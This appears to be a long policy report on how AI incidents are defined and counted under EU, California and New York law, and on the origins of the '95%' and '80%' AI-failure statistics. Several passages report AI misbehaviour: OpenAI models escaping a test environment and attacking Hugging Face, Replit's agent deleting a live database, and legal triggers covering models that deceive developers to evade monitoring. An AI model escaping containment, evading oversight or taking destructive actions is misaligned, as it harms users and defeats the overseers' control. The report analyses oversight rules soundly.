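The EU imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the largest models. The two US laws cover developers of frontier models, which California defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

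| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers | Providers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | National authorities or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
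| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| In practice from | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, kept the general reporting duty in Article 73 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. On a plain reading, Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but almost no one has to report under it yet.

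Most high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so the first totals could leave out incidents involving older systems. As companies replace or redesign those systems, more systems will fall under the duty to report, and the number of reports could rise every year even if AI did no more harm than before.

The amendments also split reports between authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will receive reports on systems it alone supervises, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Office must then pass the information to a national authority. Anyone who adds national totals to the AI Office's total could count the same incident twice.

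The reporting duty for the largest general-purpose models is already in force; the National Law Review notes that the postponement did not affect it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate reporting template for these models and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice accept more specific deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; updates every four weeks until the matter is resolved; and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

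Few other places have comparable laws. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) names China as the only jurisdiction besides the EU with a reporting duty for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, list only the EU, California and New York as having AI-specific duties. The two sources probably differ on whether China's rules count as specific to AI.

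### California's four triggers and New York's faster deadline

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
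3. Developers lose control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

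The threshold applies to a "single incident", so the unit of count matters here too. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, the deaths would clearly exceed the threshold. But 60 suicides that a chatbot contributed to in separate conversations would probably count as 60 incidents, each far below it. Conversations about suicide also don't fit any of the three kinds of behaviour.

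Only the fourth trigger covers events that have harmed nobody. It might cover a model lying to its developer during ordinary work to switch off monitoring, but it would not cover the same lie in a test designed to provoke deception, because the law excludes such tests.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses California's definition instead of the higher casualty threshold in its earlier version, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also requires a report when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, whereas California requires one only when an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

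New York could therefore receive more reports than California about the same events. If a company suspected that its model had deceived it, reported this within three days and then found that a software bug was the cause, it would add a report to New York's total but not to California's. Anyone comparing the two totals would first have to remove such false alarms.

### Six events under six definitions

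The effect of these differences is easiest to see when the same events are judged under each definition:

- **Grok:** In July 2025, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI published antisemitic posts on the social network X.
- **Jin Dong:** Scammers used deepfakes of this Chinese actor in fake online romances and took money from his fans.
- **Joann Fabrics:** Scammers used AI to build fake online shops posing as this US craft chain.
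- **Suicide:** A lawsuit blamed a chatbot for a user's death.
- **Replit:** In July 2025, this company's AI coding agent deleted a customer's live database, which the customer later recovered.
- **Waymo:** In 2026, several of the company's driverless cars entered a freeway construction closure, with no reported injuries.

The verdicts below are interpretations of the definitions, not official decisions. They are based on the current wording for every event, whenever it happened. Sidhu and colleagues report that AIAAIC counts sudden disruptions, losses, emergencies and crises that have become public, whether they caused harm or only could have.

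| Event | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD incident | OECD hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Yes: hateful posts reached the public | Yes: a public crisis that did harm | Yes: hate speech counts as a violation of rights | No: harm occurred |
| Jin Dong | Yes: deepfakes helped to take victims' money | Arguable: victims lost money, but not in a sudden event | Yes: victims lost money | No: harm occurred |
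| Joann Fabrics | Arguable: the scam might have worked without AI | Arguable: buyers lost money, but not in a sudden event | Yes: buyers lost money, and an indirect link is enough | No: harm occurred |
| Suicide | Yes: alleged harm is enough | Yes: a death, and potential harm is enough | Arguable: the chatbot's role is in dispute | Arguable: only if the chatbot did not contribute |
| Replit | Yes: the customer lost data, if only briefly | Yes: a sudden loss | Arguable: the customer recovered the data | Arguable: only if a brief loss is not harm |
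| Waymo | Arguable: depends on what prevented a crash | Yes: a disruption that could have caused harm | No: no reported harm | Yes: a crash was plausible |
| **Total** | **4 to 6** | **4 to 6** | **3 to 5** | **1 to 3** |

The lower figure in each total includes only the clear cases, and the higher figure adds the arguable ones. An event can't be both an OECD incident and an OECD hazard, so the two columns add up to at most six.

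The next table applies the EU and California definitions to the event and shows whether the AI laws now in force would require anyone to report it.

| Event | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Arguable: depends on the scale of the harm to rights | No: no injury or other trigger | Possibly, to the AI Office |
| Jin Dong | Arguable: losing one's savings may be serious harm to property | No: no sign of a billion-dollar loss | No: the scammers are not providers of a covered system |
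| Joann Fabrics | No: each buyer probably lost little | No: no sign of a billion-dollar loss | No: same reason |
| Suicide | Arguable: a death, but the cause is in dispute | Arguable: a death, but hardly a "loss of control" | Possibly, to the AI Office |
| Replit | No: the customer recovered the data | No: no injury or catastrophic risk | No: it meets neither definition |
| Waymo | No: no reported harm | No: no injury and no frontier model | No: vehicle rules apply instead |
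| **Total** | **0 to 3** | **0 to 1** | **0 to 2** |

The incident count for the same six events therefore ranges from zero to six. The AI Incident Database includes at least four of them, while neither law clearly includes any.

Two of the verdicts each depend heavily on one phrase. The OECD's definition covers the fake shops because it includes harm that AI causes "indirectly". The AI Incident Database might reject them if the scam would have worked without AI. The suicide case might fall under California's definition, but only because SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The phrase more naturally describes a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, but a lawyer could argue that a chatbot that did not follow its safety training was also out of control.

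### Meeting a definition without having to report

An event can meet a legal definition even if nobody has a duty to report it. The EU's definition covers any AI system, but Article 73 applies only to high-risk ones. None of the six events clearly involves a high-risk system, so Article 73 would probably not require a report on any of them, even after 2027.

If a driverless car killed a pedestrian in the EU, the crash would meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. But the Act leaves motor vehicles largely to separate vehicle legislation, so Article 73 would not require a report. The manufacturer would instead have to follow the reporting rules in vehicle law.

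In the Grok and suicide cases, any duty to report would come from Article 55. It would apply only if the chatbot's underlying model posed systemic risk and the event was a serious incident. In the suicide case, the lawsuit's claims would also need enough support for the provider to conclude that its model had contributed to the death.

A count of legally reported incidents would therefore be limited by the kind of company and the kind of system involved, unlike a count from an incident database. If a hospital switched from a high-risk diagnostic tool to a general chatbot from a small developer, the number of legal reports might fall even if patients came to more harm.

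### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire break-in. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, which had behaved unexpectedly during an internal evaluation.

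The break-in did not fit any of California's four triggers well. It caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, which rules out the first three. The fourth requires the model to deceive its developer, and escaping from a test environment doesn't necessarily involve deception. New York's law was not yet in force, and its shorter deadline would have made no difference because it defines a reportable incident the same way.

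Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An earlier version of the bill might have covered the break-in. A California State Assembly analysis describes amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

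OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the break-in reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

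This uncertainty could affect any future total, because two identical attacks with the same losses might count differently if one came from a released model and the other from a model still in testing.

### What regulators publish

Mandatory reports could eventually cover failures that never reach the news. But the public cannot see the reports, and regulators have little to publish so far.

In California, developers and members of the public can report incidents through a confidential portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025). State legislators may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed.

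The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack. The office must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public, so its total will depend partly on how many public reports its staff decide to examine.

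The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first summary. The definition is so narrow that the total could be zero. That would mean the office had reviewed no qualifying incidents, and it would leave out almost everything in the AI Incident Database. If the total were one or two, the office might struggle to say anything useful about the incidents without identifying the companies.

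New York's new office must also publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its first figures will come later. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in either state to disclose individual reports.

They found no requirement for the EU to combine or publish its reports either. The Commission itself may lack a full count. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many recent safety incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU. There is no official total yet to compare with the database's 362.

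### Whether near misses should count

The Hugging Face break-in did damage, but it also raises the question of whether companies should have to report dangerous events that harm nobody. Supporters of such a rule usually cite aviation. US pilots can report close calls confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish honest mistakes reported this way. Investigators can then find a confusing runway sign before it causes a crash. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

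Near misses are especially useful to count when the harm is rare. If a disaster on the scale of California's threshold happened on average once a decade, about nine annual reports in ten would show none. Those reports would look the same whether the danger was growing or shrinking. Counts of near misses, such as models evading controls, could show a change much sooner.

The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is the burden on companies and regulators. Mengesha and colleagues' figures for chatbots and self-harm imply about 29,200 undesired responses a week in December 2025. If each counted as a near miss, companies would have to report about 12,500 in every 72-hour period. Sidhu and colleagues describe how automated monitoring already produces many alerts that people have to check. A regulator could easily miss a serious warning among thousands of minor ones.

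Companies also need to know in advance what they must report. Almost any error "could plausibly" have caused harm under different circumstances, so a duty based on the OECD's definition of a hazard would leave a lot to judgement. This matters more when a mistake can lead to a fine, which under SB 53 can be up to $1 million. Worried companies might report everything, or avoid looking closely for problems they would have to report.

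These objections are strong against a general duty to report near misses, but weaker against a short list of specific reportable events. "A model left its test environment without permission" is much easier to apply than "a model could plausibly have caused harm", and it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Members of Congress have proposed a similar list in the FRONTIER bill. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm, and companies would have 72 hours to report an incident.

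A list like this would still miss unfamiliar problems, and automated monitoring won't find them all. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A voluntary, confidential reporting system like aviation's could collect such reports without requiring companies to decide whether each one meets a legal definition.

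Regulators would need to publish near misses separately from harmful incidents, because the number of near misses depends heavily on how hard a company looks for them. A developer that doubled its monitoring staff might report twice as many near misses even as its models became safer. In a combined total, that developer would look more dangerous than a competitor that had stopped looking for them.

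## The claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail

The claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail depends on which organisations are counted. If only those that ran a pilot count, the failure rate drops to about 75%. The claim goes back to *The GenAI Divide*, which Challapally and colleagues wrote in July 2025 for NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT Media Lab says NANDA develops infrastructure for networked AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

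### How the researchers gathered their data

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives. These sources differ in how useful they are for calculating a failure rate. Companies seldom announce the tools they abandoned, and a conference survey reaches only people who attend and agree to answer.

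The pilot figures seem to come mainly from the interviews. In a note beside them, Challapally and colleagues call them "directionally accurate based on individual interviews rather than official company reporting". That reasonably describes rough evidence, but a figure like 95% looks much more precise.

Interviewers asked executives how many generative AI pilots they had launched since January 2024, how many of those were now in use at scale, and whether the organisation had seen a measurable return from generative AI. The answers could have produced a proper failure rate, but Challapally and colleagues published neither the share of pilots that reached full use nor the share of organisations with no return. Werbach (2025), a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and still could not work out where the 95% came from. In a LinkedIn post, *MIT Report on Generative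 AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Werbach found the missing answers on returns especially suspicious.

### Three claims with one number

Challapally and colleagues use the figure of 5%, or its complement of 95%, in at least three ways:

| Claim | Unit of count | What the 5% achieved |
|---|---|---|
| "95% of organizations are getting zero return" | Organisations | Some return |
| "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value" | Pilots | A return in the millions |
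| "only 5% of custom enterprise AI tools reach production" | Tools | Full use |

These claims can give different failure rates for the same results. Suppose ten companies each pilot ten tools, and each company ends up with one tool in full use that saves it $200,000 a year. The failure rate is 0% if failure means that a company gets zero return, 90% if it means that a tool never reaches full use, and 100% if it means that a pilot isn't worth millions.

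Challapally and colleagues contrast the 5% of pilots that bring in millions with a "vast majority" that have no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saves a modest sum belongs to neither group.

A company could also be getting a good return from an AI tool without having a measurable effect to report. One interviewee, a vice-president of procurement at a large drug company, asked how to put a number on a tool that helps a team work faster without directly raising revenue or cutting costs.

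The claim of zero return is hardest to reconcile with Challapally and colleagues' findings on general-purpose chatbots. They write that employees who use personal AI accounts at work often get better returns than their companies' formal projects. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed reported using such tools regularly. The 95% figure makes sense only if it excludes these tools, but neither the claim about organisations nor most headlines included that qualification.

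### The chart behind the figure

The closest source for the 95% is a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool. General-purpose tools are chatbots such as ChatGPT. Task-specific tools are systems that a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts. In the chart, 60% of organisations had investigated a task-specific tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The figures for general-purpose tools were 80%, 50% and 40%.

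| Successful organisations as a share of | Task-specific tools | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 5% | 40% |
| Organisations that investigated | 5 ÷ 60 = 8% | 40 ÷ 80 = 50% |
| Organisations that piloted | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |

The same chart therefore supports failure rates from 20% to 95%. An economist studying how far custom AI has spread could reasonably use all organisations as the denominator, but a manager deciding whether to run a pilot needs the success rate among organisations that ran one. For task-specific tools, that rate is five times the rate among all organisations.

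The table below breaks down the 95%, assuming that every organisation that piloted a tool had also investigated one. The last column also assumes that the chart covers the 52 organisations in the interviews.

| Task-specific tools | Share of all organisations | Number out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Never investigated one | 40% | about 21 |
| Investigated but did not pilot | 40% | about 21 |
| Piloted without success | 15% | about 8 |
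| Successfully implemented | 5% | 2 or 3 |

Only 15% of organisations ran a pilot that had not succeeded. The 95% figure also includes the 80% that never ran a pilot, as Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out. Some of those may have looked at a tool and sensibly decided they didn't need it.

This breakdown assumes that each percentage is a share of all organisations. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, a review for the research firm Futuriom, Raynovich fairly complains that the chart does not make this clear, and that the 5% could be a share of the organisations that ran pilots. That reading is unlikely, because 20% of 52 organisations is about ten, and 5% of ten is half an organisation. In their summary, Challapally and colleagues also introduce the three percentages as shares of organisations.

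Between 40% and 45% of organisations had successfully implemented a chatbot, a task-specific tool or both, so between 55% and 60% had no success with generative AI. Many of those had not tried it. Challapally and colleagues do not define success for chatbots, so this is only a rough comparison.

"The GenAI Divide" also gives the success rate for piloted chatbots as about 83%, although its chart implies 80%. Rounding to whole percentages can't explain the difference, because the most favourable unrounded values, 40.5% and 49.5%, give only 82%. The chart's figures may have been rounded more coarsely, or different bars may use different samples, since the report notes that sample sizes vary by category. If the figures were rounded to the nearest five points, the success rate for piloted task-specific tools could be between 11% and 43%, before allowing for sampling error.

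### What counted as success

Challapally and colleagues give two definitions of success. Beside the chart, they count a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives have remarked on it "causing a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss). In the appendix, they define success as "deployment beyond pilot phase with measurable KPIs" (key performance indicators). They also report there that they measured return on investment six months after the pilot and adjusted it for department size. The appendix does not explain how they adjusted it or which definition produced the 5%.

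The two definitions can give opposite results for the same tool. The verdicts in this table are interpretations of their wording:

| What happened to the tool | Definition beside the chart | Definition in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| In full use, and staff report large time savings that nobody tracks | Success | Failure: no measurable indicators |
| In full use, with tracked indicators that show a small gain | Failure: the effect is not "marked" | Success |
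| In full use, but the savings only cover the cost | Arguable: productivity may still have risen markedly | Success, with a return of zero |
| Still in a pilot, with good early results | Probably failure: too early to call "sustained" | Failure: still a pilot |
| Dropped after the pilot showed that it did not suit the company | Failure | Failure |

A tool dropped after a pilot counts as a failure under both definitions, although the pilot may have kept the company from spending much more on an unsuitable tool. Romero (2025) argues in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* that pilots are experiments and that nobody expects a measurable profit from an early prototype. Changes in error rates or time saved would be better evidence of whether the technology works. The definition beside the chart allows for productivity, but the claim about "zero return" leaves it out.

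Wiblin combines the two definitions and describes a success as a tool with a marked and sustained effect within six months. That standard is stricter than either definition alone. It also leads him to count a project that breaks even as a failure, which is right only if the project has not markedly raised productivity.

Because returns were measured six months after a pilot, recent pilots could not count as successes unless the researchers relaxed their rule. The research ended in June 2025, so a pilot had to finish by December 2024 to be measured in time. Challapally and colleagues found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. If the pilot lasted those nine months, a large company had to start it by about March 2024, near the beginning of the period that the interview questions covered.

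Timing may also partly explain why Challapally and colleagues found that large companies were the least successful at turning pilots into full use. The best mid-sized companies took about 90 days to do this. A slower company is more likely to have pilots still under way when it is interviewed, so it will look less successful even if the same share of its pilots eventually works.

Two other figures fit neither the 5% nor the 25%. Challapally and colleagues write that custom tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools that companies built themselves. The combined rate for the two groups would therefore be between about 33% and 67%. The discrepancy may arise because deployment is an easier standard to meet than a marked and sustained effect.

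Another possible explanation is that the figures of two thirds and one third are shares of all deployments rather than success rates, since a table in the report gives almost the same figures under the heading "% of Deployments". Three deployments would produce those shares if companies had bought two of the tools and built one. This is a guess, but it would match the two or three successful organisations that the chart implies.

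### How few successes there may have been

Challapally and colleagues do not state how many organisations the 5% represents. If the base is the 52 organisations they interviewed, the figure represents two or three organisations. The table shows how uncertain the success rate would be under different assumptions. An exact 95% interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, calculated without the approximations that work badly for small numbers.

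| Possible base | Successes | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 organisations | 2 | 4% | 0.5% to 13% |
| 52 organisations | 3 | 6% | 1% to 16% |
| About 10 organisations that piloted | 2 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| About 10 organisations that piloted | 3 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 205 interviews and survey responses combined | 10 | 5% | 2% to 9% |

With three successes among 52 organisations, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. The 25% success rate among organisations that ran pilots answers the question most readers have in mind better than the 95% failure rate does, but it is far less certain. It comes from about ten organisations, so one more success or failure would move it by ten percentage points.

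The larger base of 205 would make the 5% more reliable, but it is less likely to be the right one, because Challapally and colleagues attribute the figures to interviews and some of the leaders surveyed at conferences may have worked for the same organisations. The researchers say in the appendix that they calculated confidence intervals "where applicable", but they printed none.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, and this sample was not random. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their AI projects may be unusually experimental or cautious. The resulting bias could make the estimates too high or too low, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would not remove it.

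Other figures in the report also suggest that its exact percentages deserve little weight. Challapally and colleagues write in one place that two of eight sectors show real structural change, and in another that seven of nine do not. They put the share of AI budgets going to sales and marketing at both 50% and about 70%. The budgets were also hypothetical, because the researchers had asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 among departments.

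### How the figure spread

Fortune made the figure famous on August 18, 2025, with an article whose headline stated that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies "are failing". In the article, *MIT report*, Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". This standard differs from both definitions in the underlying report, since a tool can halve a company's costs without raising its revenue. Later in the article, the 95% refers to companies rather than pilots.

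Estrada also gave the study's size as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, instead of 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. It is unclear where the larger numbers came from. They may reflect another version of the research, since Estrada had interviewed Challapally, the lead author, or they may be a mistake. Three days after Estrada's article, Kahn (2025) repeated them in the same magazine, in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

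Both articles also changed the comparison between bought and built tools. Estrada and Kahn wrote that internal projects succeeded only one third as often as purchased tools. In the report, the success rates are about 33% for internal projects and 67% for purchased tools, so internal projects succeeded about half as often.

Few readers could check any of this at the time. According to Wiblin, the report was not publicly available when the Fortune article spread. Werbach entered his details in a form on NANDA's website to get the report, received nothing and eventually found a copy in another LinkedIn post.

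But Challapally and colleagues had themselves written that 5% of integrated pilots were bringing in millions, and had referred to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". A reporter who read only the summary could reasonably have concluded that the 95% figure described pilots. The claim was still circulating in that form in November 2026, when *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026) repeated it.

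### The fall in technology shares

Technology shares fell the day after Estrada's article. According to Fortune (2025), the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, closed down 1.4% on August 19, while the broader S&P 500 lost 0.7%. The chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%. Several technology shares fell further the next morning.

Many accounts linked the fall to the report, usually with some caution. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, wrote that the fall "appeared to be sparked in part" by the 95% figure. Traders blamed the report for some of the declines, according to a Financial Times passage reproduced in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom* (2025). In AP's *Nvidia, Palantir and Other AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply* (2025), a strategist at UBS named the report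 as one possible contributor.

Investors had plenty of other reasons to sell. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared enthusiasm for AI to the dotcom bubble of the 1990s. Technology shares had risen more than 50% since April, according to the Oman Observer, and many investors already thought them too expensive. Investors were also waiting for a speech on interest rates by the head of the US central bank. Futurism cites a CNBC analysis suggesting that investors might just be taking their profits and enjoying the summer.

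The timing and the traders' comments make it plausible that the report contributed to the sell-off, but nobody can separate its effect from those of other causes. Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. If he was right, other bad news might have had the same effect. Wiblin calls the claim a myth that "moved global markets", which is stronger than this evidence supports, although he also writes, more cautiously, that it contributed to the sell-off.

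### The authors' interests and the critics' own numbers

Several critics object to the report's conclusions as well as its arithmetic. Challapally and colleagues argue that business tools fail mainly because they do not remember or learn, and that AI agents solve this problem. They name NANDA's own technology among the systems that will help, advise companies to buy tools instead of building them, and warn that time is running out. Wiblin points out that all four authors work on AI agents, two of them at MIT, one at Microsoft and one at a startup. The report has a disclaimer about the authors' employers but does not disclose these interests.

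An interest in agents gives the authors a reason to welcome evidence that existing tools fail. It does not show that they altered their results, and Kahn saw no indication that NANDA had skewed the survey. The interest matters more where conclusions depend on judgement. When Challapally and colleagues asked participants to rate the barriers to wider use, the top barrier was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about the quality of the AI's output. They still conclude that the core barrier is the tools' inability to learn. A company whose staff refuse to use a new tool may need better training or a different manager, and an agent with a longer memory might not help.

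Futuriom's collection of more than 130 companies that report gains from AI does not refute the 95% figure. Raynovich cites it to conclude that a failure rate that high is "just not possible", but admits that Futuriom looked for successes. Those 130 companies could easily belong to the successful 5% of a much larger group.

Wiblin suggests the headline should have been that a quarter of custom AI applications quickly turn a profit. However, the 25% is a share of organisations, and a tool could qualify by raising productivity without making any money. His written summary also states that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies used chatbots regularly, but in the episode the 90% refers to companies. Challapally and colleagues are partly responsible for this confusion, because their text applies the figure to companies but their chart label applies it to employees.

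### What can be said for the report

Challapally and colleagues anticipated many of these criticisms. They call their findings preliminary and warn that their sample may not represent all types of company or region. They note that organisations define success differently, and that other changes in a business make it hard to attribute a return to AI. They also write that six months may be too short to judge complex systems, which could make the success rate look too low. But their opening summary presents the 95% figure without any of these warnings, and most people saw only that figure.

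The broader finding could still be right. Even at a success rate of 25%, three out of four organisations that piloted a task-specific tool reported no marked and sustained effect. Werbach, who asked NANDA to release its data or retract the report, accepts that weak evidence of failure does not show that the pilots succeeded. He sees good reasons to doubt whether generative AI is earning enough to justify the investment in it.

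Kahn defends the 95% figure as similar to earlier results. The consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots did not reach production. Kahn also says S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots, but the 42% is the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives. By contrast, in a Wharton survey two months after the NANDA report, about three quarters of companies reported positive returns.

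The agreement with the earlier results is only rough, because the figures differ in what is counted and in the test for failure. Capgemini's figure counts pilots, while S&P Global's counts companies. An unfinished pilot that is going well counts as a failure if the test is whether it has reached production, but not if the test is whether the company has abandoned it.

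## The claim that 80% of AI projects fail

The older claim that 80% of AI projects fail has no identified set of projects behind it, whereas the 95% figure for generative AI pilots came from a known group of organisations. People usually credit the 80% claim to RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, which James Ryseff and colleagues published in August 2024. They were repeating other people's estimates when they wrote, "By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail", and they called this twice the failure rate of corporate IT projects that do not involve AI.

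### What RAND studied

Ryseff and colleagues interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers in companies and universities about why AI projects fail. They identified five root causes from the industry interviews: leaders misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem, the data are inadequate, engineers prefer the newest technology to a simpler solution, the organisation underinvests in infrastructure, or the problem is too hard for current AI.

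Measuring a failure rate requires a list of projects, a rule for deciding which ones failed, and a count. Interviews about failure can't supply these. If each of the 65 interviewees had described ten failed projects, we would have a record of 650 failures but still wouldn't know how many other projects had succeeded.

The standard for success also varied. According to *AI Apocalypse*, an online summary of the report, university researchers regarded an AI project as a success only if it led to a publication. By that standard, a model that a hospital uses every day is a failure if it led to no publication.

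RAND's advice does not depend on the 80% figure. For example, Ryseff and colleagues recommend that leaders commit each team to one problem for at least a year, which could be sensible whether 30% or 80% of projects fail. Their ranking of causes is more doubtful. Leadership ranked first, but the interviewees were data scientists and engineers, who may see their managers' mistakes more clearly than their own.

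### Where the 80% probably came from

Two earlier articles could account for RAND's sentence. In one of them, *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* (Harvard Business Review, 2023), Bojinov wrote that "some estimates" put the failure rate "as high as 80%", almost double the rate for corporate IT projects a decade earlier. The similar wording suggests that RAND used this article or its source, which Bojinov does not name. However, he gives 80% as the highest estimate, whereas RAND wrote "more than 80 percent".

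RAND's "more than" fits an older article better. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company’s A.I. project to succeed?*, referred to "a slew of recent surveys" in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. Kahn does not name the surveys either. The article is a profile of Arijit Sengupta, whose company sells AI software and promises customers that they won't have to pay unless they see a positive effect within 30 days. Kahn cites the surveys as evidence that AI often earns less than companies expect, so "failure" there probably meant a disappointing return, and a model that worked well and reached all its users could still have counted as failed.

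The 80% figure can therefore be traced only to unnamed estimates and unnamed surveys. Later writers made it sound firmer. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* calls RAND's interviews a survey, and Globaldev's *Beyond the hype* (2026), a software company's blog post, says RAND's analysts "calculated" the 80%. Tom's Hardware also changed the comparison from IT projects to technology startups. A startup's failure usually means that the whole company closes, which is much more drastic than abandoning one project.

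### A prediction about errors

The 85% figure comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner, which predicted in February 2018 that through 2022, 85% of AI projects "will deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, in algorithms or in the teams managing them (Gartner, 2018). Gartner reported in the same announcement that only 4% of the chief information officers it surveyed had implemented AI. The prediction was mostly about projects that did not exist yet, and Gartner gave no data for it.

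Gartner also did not say how many errors, or how serious, would make an outcome erroneous. Nearly every predictive model makes some errors, and a spam filter that wrongly blocks one message in a thousand may still be worth having. An accurate model that nobody uses produces no errors, but the project could still be considered a failure.

Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* identifies this sentence as the likely origin of the many articles claiming that 85% of AI projects "fail to deliver". Those articles report a forecast as a finding and treat an error in output as a failed project. Sharma's *85 Percent of Data & AI Projects Fail!* attributes the shorter claim to Gartner, then defends a high failure rate as a sign that companies are dropping bad ideas early.

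Gartner's own surveys from those years gave much more favourable results. In September 2018, Gartner (2018) reported that about 70% of 307 digital commerce organisations using or piloting AI called their projects very or extremely successful. The headline said that 70% of *projects* were successful, which is a different claim, since an organisation with one excellent project and three poor ones might still give a favourable answer. In August 2022, near the end of the forecast period, Gartner (2022) found that on average 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production. Neither survey tests the prediction, because a model can reach production, satisfy its owners and still produce biased results.

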